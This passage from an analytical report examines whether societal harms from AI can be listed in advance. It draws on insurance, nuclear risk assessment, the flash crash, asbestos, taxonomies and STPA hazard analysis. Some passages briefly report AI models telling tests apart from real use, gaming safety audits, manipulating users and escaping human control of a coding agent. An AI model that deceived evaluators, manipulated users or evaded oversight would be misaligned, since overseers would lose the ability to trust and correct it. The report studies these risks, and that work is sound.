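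Some of Beck's language is too sweeping. Insurers cover part of the cost of several society-wide risks, including terrorism, which is another of his examples. His milder claim, that the traditional methods of assessment and insurance were "no longer fully functional", fits the evidence better.

### Risks that respond to predictions

A forecast about a society can change the outcome, whereas a forecast of liver injuries does not change how livers work. A public warning that a bank may fail can start the run that makes it fail. A warning about an epidemic can persuade people to stay at home, so that fewer fall ill than predicted. A critic might then call the forecast wrong even though it was useful.

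In the lecture *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) observed that terrorists deliberately exploit a society's weak points, so the harm from terrorism no longer comes from chance. If a government publishes a list of likely targets and protects them, attackers can choose others. A year without an attack may mean that nobody tried or that the defences worked, and these explanations imply very different risks for the following year.

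AI can raise all of these problems, since criminals may use it and a reassuring test result may encourage companies to rely on it more. With AI, the technology itself may also change. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system might meet its objective in ways its designers never expected. The paper suggests that, for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

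### A difference of kind or of degree

Carpenter and colleagues place frontier AI under deep ambiguity and see it as different in kind from medicine and workplace safety, which have established models of how often known harms happen and how severe they are. For frontier AI, a better estimate of r or p would not help much if nobody could say which event it referred to.

The case for a difference of degree starts with nuclear engineers, who routinely estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 100 years, the main pump then fails to start one time in 1,000, and the backup pump fails one time in 100. The chance of all three is 1 in 10 million a year, and engineers can estimate the pumps' failure rates from tests without waiting for an accident.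 But the result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If whatever stops the main pump always stops the backup too, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000 a year.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method to AI. Assessors trace pathways from a system's capabilities to harms in society, then place the likelihood and severity of each in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the analogy has limits, and even call AI a fundamentally different class of hazard. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and lines.

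Comparing AI with nuclear power helps to show what AI risk assessment lacks. Nuclear accidents are rare, potentially enormous and hard to insure privately, but engineers understand reactor physics, plants have fixed locations, and radiation can be measured. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limits what insurers must cover, by capping liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from the nuclear case that if claims exceed what private insurers can pay, only governments can reliably ensure full compensation.

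Terrorism is harder to predict, but insurers know where their customers' buildings are and what they are worth, so they can estimate the cost of an attack that has never happened, even if they have little idea how likely it is. The US government asks them to make such estimates. For pandemics, there is a long history of outbreaks, tests that identify cases, and a theory that relates an epidemic's growth to the number of people each patient infects. Life insurers can usually treat the deaths like other deaths, although a severe pandemic would produce many claims at once.

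None of these fields meets the textbook conditions for insurability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists features that make a risk more insurable, including many independent exposures, accidental losses, a calculable chance of loss and affordable premiums. Terrorist attacks aren't accidental, and a pandemic doesn't strike people independently. *Insurability of Catastrophe Risks and Government Participation in Insurance Solutions* (Nguyen, 2013) reports that most Western governments have set up state guarantees or joint schemes with private insurers for catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that advances in AI appear to pose risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did when it was introduced, and that lawmakers could similarly assign liability and require insurance.

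Insurers and governments have worked around correlated losses, short records and fat tails in other fields, so these problems do not by themselves put AI in a separate category. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, an analyst could borrow much of the terrorism insurers' approach, starting with what the grid supplies and what a week without it would cost. Harms that nobody has described do differ in kind, because they give an analyst no pump to test and no building to value. Carpenter and colleagues are therefore right about the list of AI catastrophes as a whole, but many items already on it are closer to the problems that other fields have learned to manage.

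Proposals to insure AI catastrophes depend on this distinction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier AI companies form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, and that insurers pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. A mutual with only a handful of members would have few exposures to pool, and one event might hit several of them. Catastrophe bonds would bring in more money, but investors lose theirs only if an event named in the contract occurs. A hurricane bond can define that event by a measured wind speed, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that insurers and their customers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

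## Why societal harms are hard to describe before they happen

Many of the AI catastrophes that people have listed resemble risks that insurers and engineers already manage. Harms missing from the lists are a harder problem. If a complete list is possible, more work should eventually produce one. Otherwise, people writing laws or safety policies have to decide when to stop listing harms and how to deal with the unlisted ones.

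### The argument that no list can be complete

The argument has three premises:

1. People choose the uses of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, after its developer releases it.
2. Whether a use causes harm depends on how AI systems, users and institutions interact and respond to one another.
3. An assessor who writes a list of harms before release knows neither the uses nor the responses.

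It follows that any such list will probably omit some harms, and that the assessor cannot tell which.

*Taking apart the roads ahead*, an essay on failed predictions about information technology, observes that no one person ever seems to have foreseen all the uses of a technology. The uses of general-purpose models are especially hard to foresee because a developer may supply the same model to a hospital, a bank and a teenager.

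The second premise matters because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of applications. Suppose an assessor examines 20 AI applications and finds each safe by itself. These applications form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations of two or more. Most of these are surely harmless, but the assessor can't examine them all, and each new application roughly doubles the number of combinations.

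*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposes testing models for dangerous abilities, calls it "difficult" to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme risk. Carpenter and colleagues reply that it would be better to call it impossible.

The two papers are closer than this suggests. Shevlane and colleagues also write that nobody can fully anticipate, before release, how a model will interact with a complex environment. They apply the word "difficult" only to plausible pathways, which are a smaller set. Carpenter and colleagues mean a practical impossibility. In their model, if every possible event has some chance of happening, all of them eventually will, but probably not in any finite time.

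The premises support the claim that listing every pathway to harm is "impossible", but not that every kind of complete list is. Nobody can write down every possible game of chess, yet every finished game is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An assessor could similarly sort harms by what they damage, such as health, property or institutions, and perhaps leave nothing out. But such a list gives little idea of what to look for.

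### Abilities that nobody predicted

A developer may not know what a model can do even after releasing it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to work through a problem in steps could significantly improve its performance. A test at release could therefore have underestimated what GPT-3 could do.

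The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, warns that testing before release has become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The report adds that even developers often find it difficult to predict how models acquire new capabilities (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

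An unexpected ability makes a list of harms incomplete only if it can cause harm in a way that nobody had thought of. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies had described this harm before they knew whether their models could contribute to it, so their position was closer to Knightian uncertainty than to deep ambiguity.

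### Interaction and the flash crash of 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the day. The crash shows how a harm can arise from interactions between systems, although the trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI models.

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated and reported that a mutual fund had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 "e-mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, as a hedge against losses. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), this "hot potato" trading produced plenty of volume but little net buying. Depth on the buying side of the market fell to 1 percent of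 its morning level.

Individual shares also ran short of buyers. The automated systems of market-makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, paused when prices moved too far, as their designers intended. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that about 8,000 securities lost between 5 and 15 percent. It adds that regulators drew the lesson that high trading volume does not guarantee liquidity, the ability to trade readily without moving the price much.

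On this account, the crash required no malfunction, so an assessor who tested each program alone could have passed them all. How the crash happened remained disputed even in hindsight. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the regulators' final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the findings did not convince everyone in the business.

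Regulators introduced a remedy anyway. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new "circuit breakers", which require exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes. The rule specifies a sign of trouble but not its cause, so it can work even if the regulators' account of the crash was wrong.

### Adversaries who look for the gap

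Beck's point that terrorists exploit a society's weak points also applies to gaps in a list of harms, so an omission does more damage when someone is looking for it. If a country faces ten equally likely and equally damaging natural hazards and fully protects itself against nine, its expected loss falls by 90 percent. If it instead faces an attacker who can choose freely among ten equally damaging targets, protecting nine may not reduce the loss at all, because the attacker can choose the tenth.

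Companies can also exploit gaps in a specification. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to meet emissions limits during official tests but not on the road. Regulators had specified the pollutant, the limit and the test, but the company passed the test without reducing the harm. Shevlane and colleagues use this scandal as an analogy for how developers might train a model to pass a safety audit.

But attackers aren't usually free to choose any target. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the model. That can't be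 determined from the exercise, and developers have since released far more capable models.

### Moving baselines and disputed values

Gradual harm is easy to miss if assessors compare each year only with the year before. Suppose trust in elections falls by 2 percentage points a year, and each annual survey has a margin of error of 3 points. The difference between two surveys has a margin of about 4 points, so a typical year's fall looks like noise. After ten years, trust has fallen by 20 points. An assessor who compared each survey with the first could expect the fall to exceed the margin within three years.

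A fixed baseline does not settle whether a change is harmful. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviews 86 papers and sorts the risks into 13 categories. One category, "irreversible change", includes profound negative changes to cultural norms and human relationships. Suppose a third of adults came to confide in chatbots more than in friends. Two assessors could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether the change was negative. More data on chatbot use would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

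The review also lists the difficulty of perceiving harm as a source of systemic risk. Smuha's knowledge gap problem is an example, since a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored her.

### The worst event so far

Carpenter and colleagues warn against assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Suppose a town builds a sea wall as high as the worst flood of the past 100 years. If each year's highest flood is an independent draw from an unchanging distribution, the worst flood of the past and next 100 years combined is equally likely to fall in either century. So there is a 50 percent chance that a flood will overtop the wall within the next 100 years.

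In general, after n years of records, the chance of a new worst event within the next m years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

With only three years of records, there is a 75 percent chance that something worse than anything recorded will happen within the next nine years, if the hazard stays the same. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the worst harms may grow over time and that AI might create pathways nobody has imagined, in which case 75 percent is too low.

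An analyst who treated the flash crash as the worst that could happen would plan for a fall in prices that mostly reverses the same day. Analysts can also misjudge the kind of event as well as its size, since even a very long record of floods would not help the town foresee an earthquake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, people can change it but don't know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know enough, change has become slow and expensive.

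A technology becomes hard to change because other things come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form and obstruct control. In its first year with the biased hiring model, for example, an employer could go back to having staff read applications. Ten years later, those staff may have left, and other software may rely on the model's scores.

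Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. Waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, because rules can become as hard to change as technologies.

Collingridge wrote that *not enough* could be known early to warrant control, which still allows for some early knowledge. He also did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list several of his remedies, such as keeping other technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They add that knowledge of similar past decisions may help people avoid "big mistakes" even without detailed knowledge of the new technology.

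### Harms that follow commercial incentives

In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) summarises Collingridge's thesis as the view that predicting a new technology's risks is "a fool's errand". But he makes an exception for harms that arise when a company can profit by using its AI model against society's interests, arguing that these are "generally knowable in advance".

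His main example is advertising in Amazon's search results. Customers tended to click on products at the top of the page even when sellers had paid for those positions. On average, the most-clicked advertised products cost 17 percent more and ranked 33 percent lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon said the research overstated limited data and pointed out that it clearly labels advertisements as sponsored.

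These figures describe an advertising business that already existed, and O'Reilly cites no forecast made beforehand. Still, the reasoning relies only on facts that were available early: customers trust the top results, sellers will pay to appear there, and Amazon decides who appears.

The same reasoning gives a fairly good specification of the harm from an AI assistant that recommends products. Customers would lose money because the developer accepted payment for recommendations, and the recommended products would be more expensive or worse than the best available ones. The size of the loss is harder to predict, although the Amazon figures offer a starting point.

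O'Reilly therefore gives a good reason to think that some harms can be known early. But his method works only for harms that somebody has a commercial reason to cause or tolerate, so it is little help with terrorism or with accidents that every company involved would have paid to avoid.

### Some harms, enough harms and all harms

People in this debate can easily confuse three claims: that we can name *some* societal harms in advance, *enough* of them, or *all* of them. Unknown uses and interactions prevent anyone from listing all the pathways to harm, but people can still name some harms, and Carpenter and colleagues' own classes of AI catastrophe are examples.

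Whether people can name enough harms depends on what the list is for. A government deciding whether to fund a team of accident investigators may need only one credible harm. An insurer offering to cover any loss caused by AI needs a good estimate of nearly all possible harms.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method he credited to Alan Turing. If f of n recorded incidents are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly f/n. With 30 such incidents out of 200, that chance is about 15 percent.

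The method assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, which is doubtful when AI models and their uses keep changing. It also treats all incidents alike, so the missing 15 percent might be trivial or include a catastrophe. Finally, it needs a record of incidents, but most societal-scale harms from AI have never happened.

### Choosing a level of description

People can make a list more complete by describing harms more broadly. For example, Uuk and colleagues' category "democracy" covers the erosion of democratic processes and of public trust in institutions. Few, if any, harms to elections would fall outside this category, but it would be hard to say when one had begun. Below are invented descriptions of one concern, each more precise than the last.

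| Description | Chance that something like it happens | How people would recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of democratic accountability | Highest | Experts would probably disagree |
| Officials cannot explain decisions that they based on AI advice | Lower | Auditors could ask for reasons in a sample of cases |
| At a national benefits office, officials accept nearly every refusal an AI system recommends and cannot explain half of them | Lower still | Auditors could count the cases |
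| The same thing happens in 2028 after one supplier updates its model | Very low | Auditors could count the cases and check the update's date |

Adding detail to a predicted pathway to harm can lower its probability but never raise it. If a pathway has five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole pathway has a chance of about 3 percent (0.5⁵). Broad categories avoid this problem because they include many pathways. Suppose 100 mutually exclusive pathways could lead to the same harm, each with a probability of 0.5 percent. The harm then has a 50 percent chance of happening, but an assessor who predicts any one pathway has a 99.5 percent chance of being wrong.

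Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme risk includes some harms that are easier to measure than others. Economists could at least estimate damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the definition also includes "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", for which the paper gives no measure.

Carpenter and colleagues favour very detailed descriptions because an underwriter can put a price on them. For other purposes, a moderately detailed description often works better. The third description in the table gives auditors something to count without anyone having to guess which supplier or update will cause the problem. Circuit breakers work the same way, because a 10 percent fall in a share price can be measured whatever its cause. But this approach requires a suitable measure, and nobody has an equivalent of the share price for public trust or the quality of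 debate.

### CFCs and asbestos

One way to test whether people describe harms in time is to look at older technologies. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) reviews a century of health and environmental hazards, and two of its cases went wrong in different ways.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, are the main cause of the ozone loss in Stirling's example. The agency also classes that damage as a matter of "ignorance" before 1974, by which time CFCs had been on sale for decades. During those decades, a regulator who required a full specification of the harm before acting would not have had one.

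The agency suggests watching for properties that can predict trouble, such as how long a chemical persists in the environment. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to handle but also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. In 1960, a regulator could have noticed that CFCs were accumulating and paid someone to find out where they went, without suspecting a threat to ozone. However, watching for persistence would also put some harmless substances under suspicion.

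The harm from asbestos was described much earlier. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, jagged particles and that its effects on people who worked in it were injurious, "as might have been expected". She identified the victims and a way the dust could harm them, but did not estimate the scale. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. In *The Precautionary Principle*, a campaign group's review of the agency's book, Laurie Kazan-Allen puts the death toll from asbestos at 500,000 in six western European countries by 2029.

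The agency's preface nevertheless says that asbestos took people by surprise. Its own classification helps to explain why, because it shows that the list of harms in 1898 was incomplete. Deane had described injury from dust, but the agency lists mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that asbestos causes, under ignorance until 1959.

But factory owners could have prevented many cases of mesothelioma without knowing about it. Mesothelioma and the injury that Deane described both came from breathing the same dust, so measures against the injury would also have reduced the cancer. Her description was enough to justify controlling dust in factories, but the willingness to act on it was missing. CFCs had no known harm that could have justified controls in the same way.

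### Warnings that turn out to be wrong

These cases cannot show how often early warnings are right, because the agency studied hazards that proved real. A study of false alarms might lead to a different conclusion. The agency itself accepts that excessive precaution has downsides, including lost innovation and research that nobody pursues.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner on false alarms. They examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had presented as false alarms and judged that only four were. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not yet settled.

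The result is good evidence that critics overstated their case. Hansen and Tickner began with alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all warnings, so the result does not show that only 5 percent of warnings are false. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

The result is also hard to apply to AI, because many warnings about societal harm are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. A prediction that AI will weaken democratic accountability, for example, has no date by which it should have come true. By contrast, an ordinary audit could disprove a forecast that officials at a benefits office will be unable to explain half of their refusals by 2028.

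## Deriving possible harms from classifications and hazard analysis

An assessor can make a list of harms complete by keeping its entries broad, just as win, loss and draw cover every possible result of a chess game. Critch and Russell built such a list for societal-scale harms from AI. Other researchers have collected harms from published work or worked out how a particular system could go wrong.

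### Critch and Russell's decision tree

The tree assumes that AI has harmed a society and sorts the harm by who created the technology and what they expected. It has five yes-or-no questions. A "no" to any of them ends the sorting, and a "yes" to any of the first four leads to the next question.

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm belongs under *diffusion of responsibility*.
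2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is *bigger than expected*. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, more than half of people in their twenties come to use a chatbot for advice on stress. Whole groups of friends get the same advice and quit their jobs or courses together.
3. Did the creators expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is *worse than expected*. For example, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about the recipient, and much of the population becomes distrustful.
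4. Did the creators intend to harm anyone? If not, the harm comes from *wilful indifference*, as when a company keeps a profitable system despite employees' warnings.
5. Were the creators mainly acting for a state? If not, the harm is *criminal weaponisation*, such as terrorism. If they were, it is *state weaponisation*, in war or law enforcement.

The "production web" is a story about diffusion of responsibility. Competing companies sell software that advises managers, who soon let it run their staff. Fully automated businesses work faster and more cheaply, so their competitors automate too or fail. Living standards rise at first. Then automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing start trading mainly with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. Their goals are a mixture of profit, size and market share, learned by imitating human executives.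 The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on them for basic needs and can't easily stop them.

The story comes close to a full specification. It describes what would be harmed, how, and how badly, but it gives only a weak sign for recognizing the harm because the change is too gradual for the characters to notice in time. Critch and Russell suggest that an institution should assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect its automated economy. A finding that it cannot would be a usable sign, and it could come long before anyone ran short of water.

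### What exhaustiveness costs

Safety engineers use the same principle in fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and divides its possible causes into branches. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints. In Critch and Russell's tree, every harm gets a "yes" or "no" to the first question, every harm with a "yes" gets a "yes" or "no" to the second, and so on. People may disagree about what counts as a "major" impact, but that only moves a harm from one type to another.

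Critch and Russell acknowledge that exhaustiveness doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. They chose accountability because it suggests where to look for risks and which policies might help.

An assessor needs more than the category "worse than expected" to know what to measure. Besides the email assistant, the category includes a story in which governments negotiate treaties through an AI mediator. The mediator learns to settle small disputes while making the agreements ever more complicated, and wars become more frequent. The two stories have different victims, pathways and signs, and have in common only that the creators meant well and were wrong. The details that could be measured are in the stories, which Critch and Russell had to invent.

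The shared hiring model, which leads five large employers to reject the same 10,000 qualified people, could also fall into more than one category. If the vendor expected no serious risk, the harm counts as "worse than expected". If the vendor knew about the bias and sold the model anyway, it counts as "wilful indifference". The category matters for assigning blame, but the applicants lose the same jobs in both cases.

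### Taxonomies compiled from published work

A taxonomy compiled from the literature has more concrete entries. Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases for work on AI containing phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm". Three reviewers screened 1,781 documents and kept 86 papers. Guided by the definition and examples of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act, the team sorted what they found into 13 risk categories and 50 sources of those risks, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility. They recorded other researchers' claims without judging whether they were plausible, and excluded blogs, newspapers and anything not in English.

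Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing classifications of AI risk. They started with 43 documents and by March 2025 had extracted 1,612 risks from 65. They chose the published classification that fitted best, sorted the risks into it, and changed its categories wherever a risk did not fit. The result has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, divided into 24 subdomains. A second classification sorts the same risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it does so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after deployment.

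On average, a document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 19. Only 5 percent of the documents discussed risks from interactions between several AI systems, even though the 2010 flash crash had shown that trading programs could do damage together. A company relying on a typical published list would therefore miss two thirds of the subdomains other researchers had already identified.

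Neither project can identify a harm that all its sources missed. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, so they could not include a harm that no publication had described. How often a risk appears also reflects how much researchers write about it, which may have little to do with how likely it is.

The repository could still help someone think of a new harm. Its three questions about cause have eight combinations of answers, excluding ambiguous cases, and crossing these with the 24 subdomains gives a grid of 192 cells. An assessor could look for empty cells and ask whether any plausible harm belongs there. Some of these combinations would make no sense, and the assessor would have to think of the harms for the rest.

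*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) covers one domain in more depth. It uses literature and six expert interviews to link structural conditions, such as weak regulation, to environmental damage through mechanisms that amplify harm. One such mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. This adds pathways to the list of harms, although most of them still come from earlier publications.

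### From a system's capabilities to its effects on society

Assessors can also start with the AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise assessing only a selection of commonly cited hazards. In their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, assessors go through a system's "aspects", including its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields and affordances (the actions its setting makes possible). They then ask which parts of society these aspects could affect and trace the pathways to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

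For the hiring model, the relevant capability might be scoring thousands of applications in minutes, and the affordance might be rejecting people without a recruiter's approval. Working forwards, an assessor would trace the effects of the scores on the labour market, where the same people fail to get interviews at one employer after another. Working backwards from long-term unemployment in one ethnic group, the assessor would ask what could have kept its members out of work. Both analyses include automatic rejection as a step, so having a recruiter read the rejected applications might prevent the harm.

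Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, so their estimates can span a wide range. If a pathway has three steps and an assessor can say only that each has a 1 to 10 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole pathway has a chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but it may be enough to rank the risk below one that is likely to occur every year. The method also requires assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

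Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim that assessors will find every pathway. They recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimates for unforeseen harms, though the size of that buffer would be a guess.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even if every part of a system works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company near Seattle that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the boat's movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off. The ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, although neither the cars nor the ferries had malfunctioned.

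In the first of the analysis's four steps, analysts list the *losses*, which are outcomes unacceptable to people with a stake in the system, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition of hazard is narrower than the usual one because it covers only states that the system's designers or operators can control.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what can direct each part of the system and what feedback each part returns. The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, which would lead to a hazard in a particular context. An action can be unsafe because a controller does not take it, takes it at all, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". Like Critch and Russell's tree, the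 categories are complete only in form, since they cover only the control actions that an analyst has thought to put in the diagram.

Finally, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action or why a safe one might not have its intended effect. This step is more open-ended. In his course slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

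### A worked example: one hiring model, five employers

An STPA of the shared hiring model might define the system as the five employers, the vendor and a regulator that can order the vendor to suspend the model.

**Losses and hazards.** Qualified people lose the chance of a job, and society loses equal treatment in hiring. The hazard is that all five employers wrongly reject the same people. An analyst who drew the system boundary around one employer would miss this hazard, because that employer would see only its own 10 percent error rate.

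In this control structure, the regulator can direct the vendor, the vendor can update or suspend the model, and the employers can accept or override its scores. Employers get feedback on the people they hire, but none on how well the people they rejected would have done.

**Unsafe control actions.** Each category gives at least one:

| Why the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The vendor does not suspend the model when it is rejecting qualified members of one group |
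| Someone takes it | An employer rejects a qualified applicant on the score alone while the other four rely on the same score |
| It comes at the wrong time | The vendor sends out a corrected model after the employers have finished the year's hiring |
| It stops too soon | Employers stop checking a sample of rejections while the vendor is still updating the model |

**Loss scenarios.** The vendor might not suspend the model, for any of several reasons. It may have no data on rejected applicants. It may believe they can find work elsewhere, which was true when only one employer used the model. Or its procedures may require a customer to complain first, and an employer that has filled its vacancies has no reason to complain. Even if the vendor does suspend the model, some employers may go on using stored scores.

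The regulator could supply the missing feedback by pooling the five employers' decisions and having recruiters reread a sample of the applications that all five had rejected. The recruiters would find many qualified applicants if the employers shared a biased model, but almost none if the employers' errors were unrelated. The analysis therefore gives people a way to recognise the harm, which was the hardest part to specify when the case first came up.

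But the analysis did not reveal that unequal treatment was a harm. Leveson and Thomas say that stakeholders must identify the losses before any analysis begins. If employers had been the only stakeholders consulted, they might have listed unfilled vacancies and legal costs, and the analysis could have omitted equality.

### Adapting the method to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, ran into this problem when they applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and software that turns text into images. They recommend taking losses from existing taxonomies, regulations and research with affected communities. Literature reviews that produce taxonomies are therefore useful for hazard analysis, because analysts can take losses from a taxonomy and then use STPA to find the pathways that lead to them. However,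 an analysis that takes its losses from a taxonomy will miss any that the taxonomy omits.

The image software was harder to analyse because it has no fixed purpose. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague as a system boundary, because nobody could tell which hazards were controllable within it. They narrowed the boundary to creating and publishing a specific output, such as a storyboard for a video. Someone analysing a general-purpose model would similarly have to choose particular uses, and could miss harms from the others.

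Rismani and colleagues also added loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards. They observed that an AI system's role can depend on the rules around it. A hospital's warning system only provides advice if doctors may ignore it, but it effectively controls their decisions if the hospital requires them to follow it. A hiring score would also effectively control recruiters' decisions if they needed a manager's permission to override it.

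### Applications to frontier AI

Several recent papers apply STPA to the most capable AI systems, mostly to study the risk of people losing control of them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes losses as large as extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose a much narrower system. They used public documents to model a generic AI company whose coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, works on the company's own code.

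One of their unsafe control actions is a stop command given after the agent has already done damage. The safety team may have recognised the problem but needed several approvals, or the warning may have reached them late. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal either delay. With a related method, Carlucci and colleagues also found that companies' published safety frameworks give someone the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but name nobody with the authority to reduce it. They caution that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents.

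They describe the findings as candidates that they have not confirmed in practice, and note that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. They also leave societal losses outside the system boundary, because including them would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. This is sensible for a company trying to improve its controls, but it leaves out the harms that make loss of control a concern for people outside the company.

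Carlucci and colleagues also chose not to estimate probabilities because, they argue, there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps and no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate. The probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend might help a company that has records of smaller incidents, but an outsider with only public documents would mostly be recording guesses.

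### Whether the methods find what experts miss

The strongest claim for STPA comes from its developers, Leveson and Thomas. They report that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, so they could not work backwards from it, and only STPA identified the cause. But the comparisons were with other structured methods, so they do not show how well experts would have done without one. They also did not test whether STPA can find societal harms from AI.

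The evidence from AI is weaker. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with specialists. Agreement suggests that the hazards are realistic, but it can't show that STPA found anything the specialists would have missed.

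None of these studies reports a controlled test of whether the methods uncover AI harms that unaided experts overlook. Researchers could run one by giving two groups of experts the same description of an AI system and the same amount of time, with only one group using STPA. They would then check whether each group had identified the causes of a real incident that neither had been told about. This could work for failures inside a single company, but most societal-scale harms from AI have no past incident to use in such a test.

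## Imagining harms with scenarios and expert estimates

Hazard analysis begins with a particular system, such as a hiring model and the five employers that use it. People can also begin with a disaster that has never happened. One person writes a detailed account of it, and another estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. Insurers in the United States already do part of this for terrorism.

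### The terrorism insurance data call

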